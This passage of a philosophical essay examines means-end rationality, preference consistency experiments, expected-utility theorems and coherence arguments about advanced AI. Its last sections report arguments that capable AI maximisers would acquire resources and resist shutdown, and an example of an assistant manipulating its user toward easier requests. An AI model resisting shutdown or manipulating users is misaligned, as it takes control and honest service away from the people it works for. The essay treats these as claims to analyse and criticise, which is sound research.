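The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a connection of this kind in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He argued that a rule of deduction is justified if it fits the inferences we make and accept, and that we drop a rule if it allows inferences we won't accept. The inferences, in turn, are justified if they fit the rules. We adjust each to the other until they agree, a method philosophers now call reflective equilibrium.

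If we justify the means-end principle this way, it matters a great deal whether our practice is any good. Suppose a medieval faculty of medicine had compared its rules for bloodletting with its professors' judgements about particular patients, and revised both until they matched. The rules and judgements would have agreed, but the treatment would still have killed people. Millgram thinks that anyone who appeals to accepted practice to justify rules of practical inference is in the same position, because our accepted practice is mostly bad.

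Some philosophers refuse to believe that our judgements about value could be mostly off track. Sharon Street, for example, treats this as an implausible conclusion that a good theory should avoid. Millgram thinks our judgements are wildly off track and that the urgent question is what to do about it. Others have told him that reflective equilibrium only explains what "valid" means. He answers that he has never seen an argument for this, and that it would be a terrible theory of the word's meaning.

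He is persuasive about Goodman's method, but the means-end principle may not depend on that method. Brunero defends the principle by appealing to what intentions are for, and Korsgaard by appealing to what agency is, and neither has to assume that people usually reason well. The doctors' record is also stronger evidence against their beliefs about the body than against their way of getting from beliefs to action, just as a false conclusion validly drawn from false premises isn't evidence against the rules of logic.

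### Using what the argument doubts

Millgram's argument seems to depend on the kind of reasoning he doubts we can do. He has to say what different parts of the mind are for, and nobody could understand such claims or have grounds to believe them without some competence in means-end reasoning. He admits this in a note and thanks Christoph Fehige for pressing him on it.

The admission would refute the claim that people can't do anything effectively, but he explicitly denies making that claim. People can recognize that a remedy has failed even if they are bad at finding one that works, as most patients are. If the extreme form of nihilism is meant mainly to expose a problem for more moderate views, it can do so even if nobody could consistently believe it.

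The sham-controlled trials are harder for him to accommodate, because they are a way of working out what to do. Buchbinder's team wanted to know whether to inject cement, chose a procedure that could answer the question, and got a result that other doctors could act on. If there were no such thing as rationally working out what to do, we would have to describe this some other way, and it is hard to think how. The evidence suggests that people are bad at working out what to do when they trust their impressions, and much better at it when they count the results.

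Even measuring performance can lead to bad decisions. Investors compare each fund with others of the same kind to see which managers are skilful. A manager whose fund may hold only small companies then has to sell shares in any company that does so well it is no longer small. He may also have to buy shares he expects to fall, because his target is to beat a falling index. Millgram adds that if we are bad at choosing goals as well as means, getting better at pursuing our goals could leave us worse off.

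### Dasgupta's nihilism

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta also defends a view he calls practical nihilism, but it doesn't depend on how well anyone reasons. He argues that questions about what to do, who to be or what to value have no right or wrong answers, because no way of evaluating options is privileged over the others. An ordinary patient and the minimiser use standards that favour different drugs, and on Dasgupta's view nothing makes either standard the right one to use.

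If everyone turned out to be excellent at finding effective means, Millgram would be refuted, but Dasgupta's position would be unaffected. If one way of evaluating options really were privileged, people could still be as bad at using it as Millgram thinks they are.

Dasgupta's view bears more directly on whether an agent can reject the means-end principle without making a mistake. If he is right, neither rejecting the principle nor following it is a mistake. The traveller who won't decide to buy his ticket would still be incoherent, but he would not be wrong to prefer incoherence. Anyone who thinks he would be wrong has to explain what privileges coherence, and philosophers have not agreed on a reason to be coherent. The traveller still has to do something before the ticket office closes, and Dasgupta's view doesn't help him choose. He will have to evaluate his options somehow, and in practice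 he will probably use his own ends.

### Choices that run in a circle

Psychologists have tested preference consistency by asking people to choose. Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment and reported it in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
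| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

A shaded sector on a wheel showed each gamble's chance of winning, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore such small differences and go for the bigger prize, and so choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, so they might choose e over a, completing a cycle like the coffee drinker's.

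Tversky tried the gambles on 18 students and kept the eight who showed some tendency to choose this way. Each then faced every pair twenty times, and most of the eight showed the cycle. None had realised that their preferences were intransitive, and some later denied it and asked to see the record.

Because Tversky selected his subjects, we can't infer from the experiment how common such cycles are. The statistics are also a problem, because people don't choose the same gamble all twenty times, and Tversky had to decide what transitivity requires of choices that vary. He used weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also choose x over z at least half the time.

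Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Tversky's test is the wrong one. Suppose a woman has three moods, each a third of the time. From best to worst, she ranks three gambles x, y, z in one mood, y, z, x in another, and z, x, y in the last. She chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. She therefore fails the test, even though her ranking is transitive at every moment.

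They proposed asking whether some mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices. For any three options, this requires that

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

where P is the proportion of times a person makes each choice. The woman with three moods just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who went round the cycle 90 per cent of the time would score 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 and fail. When they re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies of intransitive choice, they found that much of the data fitted transitive preferences. They also ran a new experiment in which 18 people chose repeatedly among similar gambles with updated prizes, and transitive rankings could account for nearly all of the results.

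So there is less evidence of cyclic preferences than psychologists once thought. But the method behind this finding counts people's preferences as transitive even if their rankings change from one choice to the next. Someone whose ranking changes that often can be consistent at every moment and still undo her own work, as Vera did when her priorities shifted in July.

How much people's preferences vary may depend on how we measure them. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults and repeated them with 109 of them six months later. People's stated attitudes to risk were fairly stable, and different questionnaires gave similar results. Their choices in games and lotteries were less stable, and a person who was bold in one game was often cautious in the next. Experiments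 with gambles may therefore make people look more fickle than they are about things they have had time to think about.

Breaking an axiom is also different from rejecting it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had people pick, with money at stake, the axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The same people then chose among lotteries. When someone's choices broke an axiom she had picked, the experimenters showed her the conflict and let her reconsider. Many people had picked the standard axioms, and many changed their choices to fit, treating the violation as a mistake. The experiment suggests that much inconsistent choice comes from people who accept the axioms and don't notice when they break them. It can't show that the axioms bind anyone who doesn't want to follow them.

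## What the model of a maximising agent assumes

Economists and computer scientists often start with an imaginary agent that maximises the expected achievement of its ends. An agent has to meet several separate conditions to fit this model, so it doesn't describe everyone who knows what she wants and tries to get it.

Suppose Vera is such an agent. Her ends must have weights, so let Portuguese again count twice as much as driving. She must use these weights and her credences to score her plans, and then choose the plan with the higher score. Lisbon scores 1.4 and staying at home scores 1.1, so she must choose Lisbon.

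This description already contains all three principles. Vera puts her ends in order when she weights them. Scoring her plans makes her preferences complete and transitive, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, and "greater than" is transitive. She takes the most effective means, not just the necessary ones, when she chooses the plan with the highest score. But the model doesn't include intentions. Vera could recalculate her scores every minute and never settle on a plan, and then the means-end principle would have nothing to apply to.

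The description also contains a rule about risk. Buchak's cautious agent weights her ends, has complete and transitive preferences, and always takes the option she ranks highest. But she doesn't follow the rule about risk, so she doesn't maximise expected utility.

If "rational" just means "maximising expected utility", anyone who rejects one of the principles is irrational by definition. To find out whether they are irrational in any other sense, we can look at what theorists must assume to show that an agent maximises expected utility.

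### Four models

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's ranking of lotteries whose chances it knows, as a roulette player does.

People rarely know the exact chances outside games of chance. The American statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), therefore derived probabilities from preferences as well. In his model, an act is a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world. Suppose a farmer would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than if it stays dry. She must think rain more probable, and enough preferences like this one fix an exact probability. But Savage had to assume that she has preferences over every such list, including impossible ones, such as a list that gives her a picnic in the sunshine even in states where it is raining.

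Savage's model works best when the agent's acts don't affect which state of the world she is in, so it is awkward to apply to a patient whose recovery depends on the drug she takes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The patient ranks "I take drug A" and "I recover" by how much she would welcome learning that each is true. The value of "I take drug A" is then the drug's expected utility, which for her is 0.8. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. One of its axioms is that if two propositions can't both be true, learning that one or the other is true can't be better news than the better of them or worse news than the worse. Preferences that meet the axioms usually fit more than one set of credences.

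Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, started from utilities instead. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. They treated the rewards as given and derived the probabilities. Their agent considers contracts that pay or cost it some reward depending on what happens, and it must meet four conditions:

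- It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- It finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract rejectable.
- It accepts any sum or multiple of contracts that it accepts.
- It accepts a contract that cannot lose, and does not accept one that is certain to lose.

Sunehag and Hutter proved that such an agent behaves as if it had probabilities and accepted contracts with a positive expected reward. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a contract that pays 4 if it rains and costs 1 if it stays dry. Its probability of rain must be 0.2, because 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. They call these probabilities implicit, since the agent could be a dog or a set of rules that never represents a probability. They also point out that an agent with only one task may not need exact probabilities. To choose between two equally good pizza companies, you only need to know which is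 more likely to deliver on time.

| Model | What the agent ranks | Probabilities | Utilities | Main assumptions besides completeness and transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries with known chances | Assumed | Derived | Independence and continuity |
| Savage | Acts, as lists of consequences | Derived | Derived | A version of independence, and preferences over every possible list |
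| Jeffrey | Propositions, including those about acts | Derived, but usually not uniquely | Derived | "A or B" ranks no higher than the better and no lower than the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | Contracts that pay rewards | Derived | Assumed, as rewards | Sums of acceptable contracts are acceptable, and certain losses are not |

### Where the maximising comes from

All of these models require more of an agent than coherent beliefs. A gambler who knows every chance in the casino can still have cyclic preferences among the bets. So can the woman comparing three flats, even if her credences about their light, size and rent are coherent. Savage and Jeffrey inferred an agent's credences from its preferences, but the inference doesn't work in reverse. Dutch-book arguments don't rule out cyclic preferences either. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that they constrain only an agent's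 credences, not its preferences.

The assumption of maximising is easiest to see in the reinforcement-learning model. Suppose a minimiser accepts contracts whose expected reward is negative or zero and rejects those whose expected reward is positive or zero. She has a verdict on every contract, gives opposite verdicts on opposite contracts, and accepts every sum and multiple of the contracts she accepts. She can assign rain a probability of 0.2, as anyone else can. She breaks only the last condition, because she accepts contracts that are certain to lose. The monk who wants nothing breaks it too, because he is indifferent between accepting a certain loss and refusing it. So the model yields a maximiser only because it assumes that the agent wants reward and acts accordingly.

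The other three theorems concern how an agent ranks its options, but they do not establish that it chooses the one it ranks highest. Many theorists have connected the two by equating what an agent prefers with what it chooses.

### If preference is choice

The slogan of this approach is that preference is "revealed in choice". Hubin points out that this could be the modest claim that people's choices are good evidence of their preferences. But according to the doctrine of revealed preference, preferring one thing to another just *is* choosing it, or being disposed to choose it.

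Hubin quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who complained in 1977 that on this definition "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency". Hubin thinks even inconsistency is no escape, because behaviour is part of nature and nature contains no contradictions. Arnold, who enjoyed paying his way round the spa, behaved just like a money pump. We judge the coffee drinker differently only because we refuse to believe that any sensible desires explain his swaps, and anyone who infers preferences from behaviour alone has no grounds for refusing.

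For any agent, we can easily write down a utility function that fits its behaviour by assigning 1 to the history in which it does exactly what it actually does and 0 to every other history. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even an "agent" that does nothing then counts as a maximiser.

A principle that fits whatever an agent does can't guide the agent's actions, which is one half of the dilemma Korsgaard posed for Humeans. According to Hubin, the doctrine can't predict or explain much either. We can't predict from Arnold's evening where he will go tomorrow unless we know whether he wanted warmth, exercise or variety. We also don't explain his behaviour by citing utilities that merely summarise it.

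Hoffmann (2009), in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, gives an example where this matters for policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued that unemployment is partly voluntary, because a worker can always find some job at once. Hoffmann imagines Castro, a construction worker who earned 2,000 rand a month until he lost his job in a recession, and who could now get work for 1,500. If preference is choice, Castro prefers unemployment, and some economists infer that public works projects wouldn't help. But he may be looking after his children, or avoiding co-workers who harass him because he is a foreigner. Or he may just like staying in bed in the mornings, in which case a job as a night watchman would suit him equally well. These explanations all fit what he has done so far, but they predict different responses if a nursery opened nearby.

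A longer record of the agent's choices might narrow the possibilities, but Hoffmann doubts that it would leave only one. She argues that an economist who interprets the agent's choice has already distinguished the agent's means from his ends, even if the theory makes no such distinction.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve the problem. AI researchers who infer people's preferences from their choices often use a model called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to

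exp(β · EU(*c*)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect maximiser. Take a patient for whom drug A has an expected utility of 0.8 and drug B 0.3. If β is 4, she takes A about 88 per cent of the time. The model normally keeps β at zero or above, but a value of −4 would describe an unreliable minimiser, who takes A about 12 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to stay ill and has a β of +4 would also take A about 12 per cent of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the hypothesis that people are minimising the satisfaction of their preferences.

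To tell that an agent has failed to maximise, we therefore need information about its ends besides what it did. If Castro has told his wife that he would take any job, and is dejected whenever an application fails, we can say that staying in bed on the morning of an interview doesn't serve his ends. We could also assume what his ends are, as economists assume that firms want profits. The assumption may be false, but it lets us identify firms that pursue profits badly. Hubin concludes that we should give up revealed preference as a definition of utility, and that instrumental theories of rationality don't need it.

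### What an agent who breaks an axiom shows

Even when we know an agent's ends, what we can conclude from her violating an axiom depends on the axiom's purpose. One example is the woman whose preferences among three flats run in a circle, assuming we have ruled out any hidden concern that would remove the cycle.

If transitivity is meant to describe how people behave, she is a counterexample to it, just as Allais's and Ellsberg's subjects are counterexamples to independence. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that Savage's theory does not adequately describe human behaviour and is "better suited as a normative theory or design principle in artificial intelligence". A description can survive some counterexamples if it is roughly right on average, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from the model systematically. For example, they respond to how a choice is worded and misjudge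 very high and very low probabilities, so their errors won't cancel out.

An observer who uses transitivity to interpret the woman, and tries to work out from her preferences how much she values each flat, will find that no set of utilities fits. She may have no settled view of the flats, or utilities may be a poor way to represent the view she has. In either case, the observer's failure to ascribe utilities to her doesn't show that she has done anything wrong.

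Hoffmann thinks interpretation has stronger implications. She argues that to explain what someone does as rational action, we must assume that the instrumental principle governs it, and that we all share this standard because we all have ends. The first claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish the second. To explain why Castro caught the bus to an interview, we have to assume that he takes what he believes are the means to his ends, but not that he *ought* to. Hoffmann could reply that explaining an action as *rational* means showing that it met a standard. But then someone who rejects the standard has merely done something that we must explain in another way.

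If transitivity is a norm, the woman is at fault for violating it, and her case is not evidence against the axiom. But the norm then needs support, such as Gustafsson's money-pump arguments. An engineer might instead adopt the axiom as a specification. A machine with cyclic preferences would then fail to meet the specification, but it would not refute the axiom or violate a requirement of reason.

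People can make the model look stronger than it is by switching between these uses. An economist might claim that everyone maximises utility and, when shown Allais's results, reply that those subjects were irrational. If then asked why they should be rational, he might answer that everyone maximises utility anyway. Each reply may sound reasonable, but the first treats maximising utility as a standard people can fail to meet, and the second treats it as something everyone already does.

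### Whether capable machines would become maximisers

Some writers on artificial intelligence accept that people are not maximisers but use the model to predict that sufficiently capable machines will be.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he wrote that systems that improve themselves will converge on a design derived from von Neumann's work in economics. Omohundro (2008) added that they will come to represent their goals as utility functions. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a program meant to play both chess and checkers, which has to decide which to play and how to weigh one against the other. Vera has the same problem with driving and Portuguese. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity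 for it to improve itself.

This argument assumes that the machine already pursues its ends effectively enough to repair itself when it finds a fault. A minimiser that could rewrite its own program would choose the change that did it the least good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued from cases in which inconsistent choices waste something the agent wants. In one case from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He has paid $1 million for one life but refused to pay about $33,000 each for three others, so no single price per life fits both decisions. If he had bought the machine instead of the transplant,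 he would have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less. Yudkowsky concludes that if Robert can't save more lives by moving money around, we can describe him as trading dollars for lives at a consistent price, even if he never thinks of one.

Yudkowsky says he hasn't proved that Robert must want to save as many lives as possible. So his argument, like Omohundro's and the money-pump arguments, assumes that the agent pursues its ends.

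*There are no coherence theorems* sets out the general argument as follows:

- An agent that we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People who make this argument typically add that such maximisers would probably seem goal-directed, acquire resources and resist being shut down. Critics dispute different steps of the argument.

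Elliott Thornley, who set out the argument in this form, denies that agents who aren't maximisers must be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Yudkowsky said that his own examples were not proofs and that, as far as he understood, the real argument was the mathematician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Thornley checked this and the other theorems people had cited. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey aren't about dominated strategies. Wald's theorem implies that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will pursue a dominated strategy. Thornley finds a related mistake in Omohundro's 2007 paper, where Omohundro overlooks completeness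 and so treats preferences without cycles as if they had to form a single ranking. Vera's preferences, for example, have no cycles, but she can't rank her two summers.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples helps show why completeness matters. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. Yudkowsky connects the loss with her lack of a consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges.

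But if Alice knows all the offers in advance, she can avoid waste without such a rate. Suppose she refuses the middle trade and accepts the other two, which leaves her with 3 apples and 2 oranges. She could not have had more of one fruit without less of the other. Yet no fixed rate fits her choice. Her final bundle is worth at least as much as the fruit she started with only if an orange is worth at least 5 apples. But it is worth at least as much as the 3 oranges she would have had after the first trade alone only if an orange is worth at most 3 apples. A utility function that favoured a mix of fruit would fit her choice, but she doesn't need one to avoid waste.

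Yudkowsky could reply that Alice should toss a coin to decide between keeping her original fruit and making only the first trade. On average, that would give her 4 apples and 2 oranges. But she would actually end up with either 8 apples and 1 orange or just 3 oranges. The average is a reason to toss the coin only if she already values gambles by their expected results, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

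The philosopher Adam Bales rejects more of the argument. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how maximisers will behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report his view that behaving like a maximiser can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits.

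Satisfying the axioms can take more computation than an agent can manage. Suppose a machine has to choose which of 40 items to pack, and the value of each depends on which others it packs. There are about a trillion combinations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Modibo Camara showing that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent that insists on satisfying them anyway might have to give up even roughly maximising the utility function it started with, in which case consistency makes it less effective.

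Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But he thinks a machine much more intelligent than us may look coherent because we can't spot its mistakes. For the same reason, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster does well to assume that every move is good. This may justify modelling the machine as a maximiser when we lack better information, but it doesn't show that the machine's preferences satisfy the axioms.

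Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to what people infer from the conclusion. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. It follows that a machine could maximise a utility function without pursuing any goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the same triviality problem with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He might seem to have been money-pumped, but he may just have wanted to visit Paris for a while. Similarly, a creature that only twitches may care about having exactly that history.

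AI Impacts nevertheless thinks that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Its *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that these arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their preferences, so some possible creatures would be under no such pressure. This seems right, so we have to know something about a machine's preferences before we can use the arguments to predict what it will do.

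A theorist can supply that information by restricting what the agent cares about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a model in which the result of each action is certain and value depends only on the state of the world at some final time. If the traveller cares only about where he is and how much money he has on Sunday night, flying to Paris and back on Saturday wastes two fares. Under this restriction he can fail, but it would be a mistake to impose it on someone who wanted a day in Paris. Whether the restriction is true of a particular machine depends on how people built and trained it.

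If we don't have to build maximisers, we might have reasons not to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that adds up its rewards from all the instructions it receives. It would get more reward if its user asked for easier things, so it would have an incentive to talk her into doing so. They suggest giving an assistant complete preferences within each task but none between different series of tasks. It would then do each task as well as it could, without trying to influence which tasks it got. Gustafsson would count these gaps in its preferences as irrational, but here they would be deliberate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.
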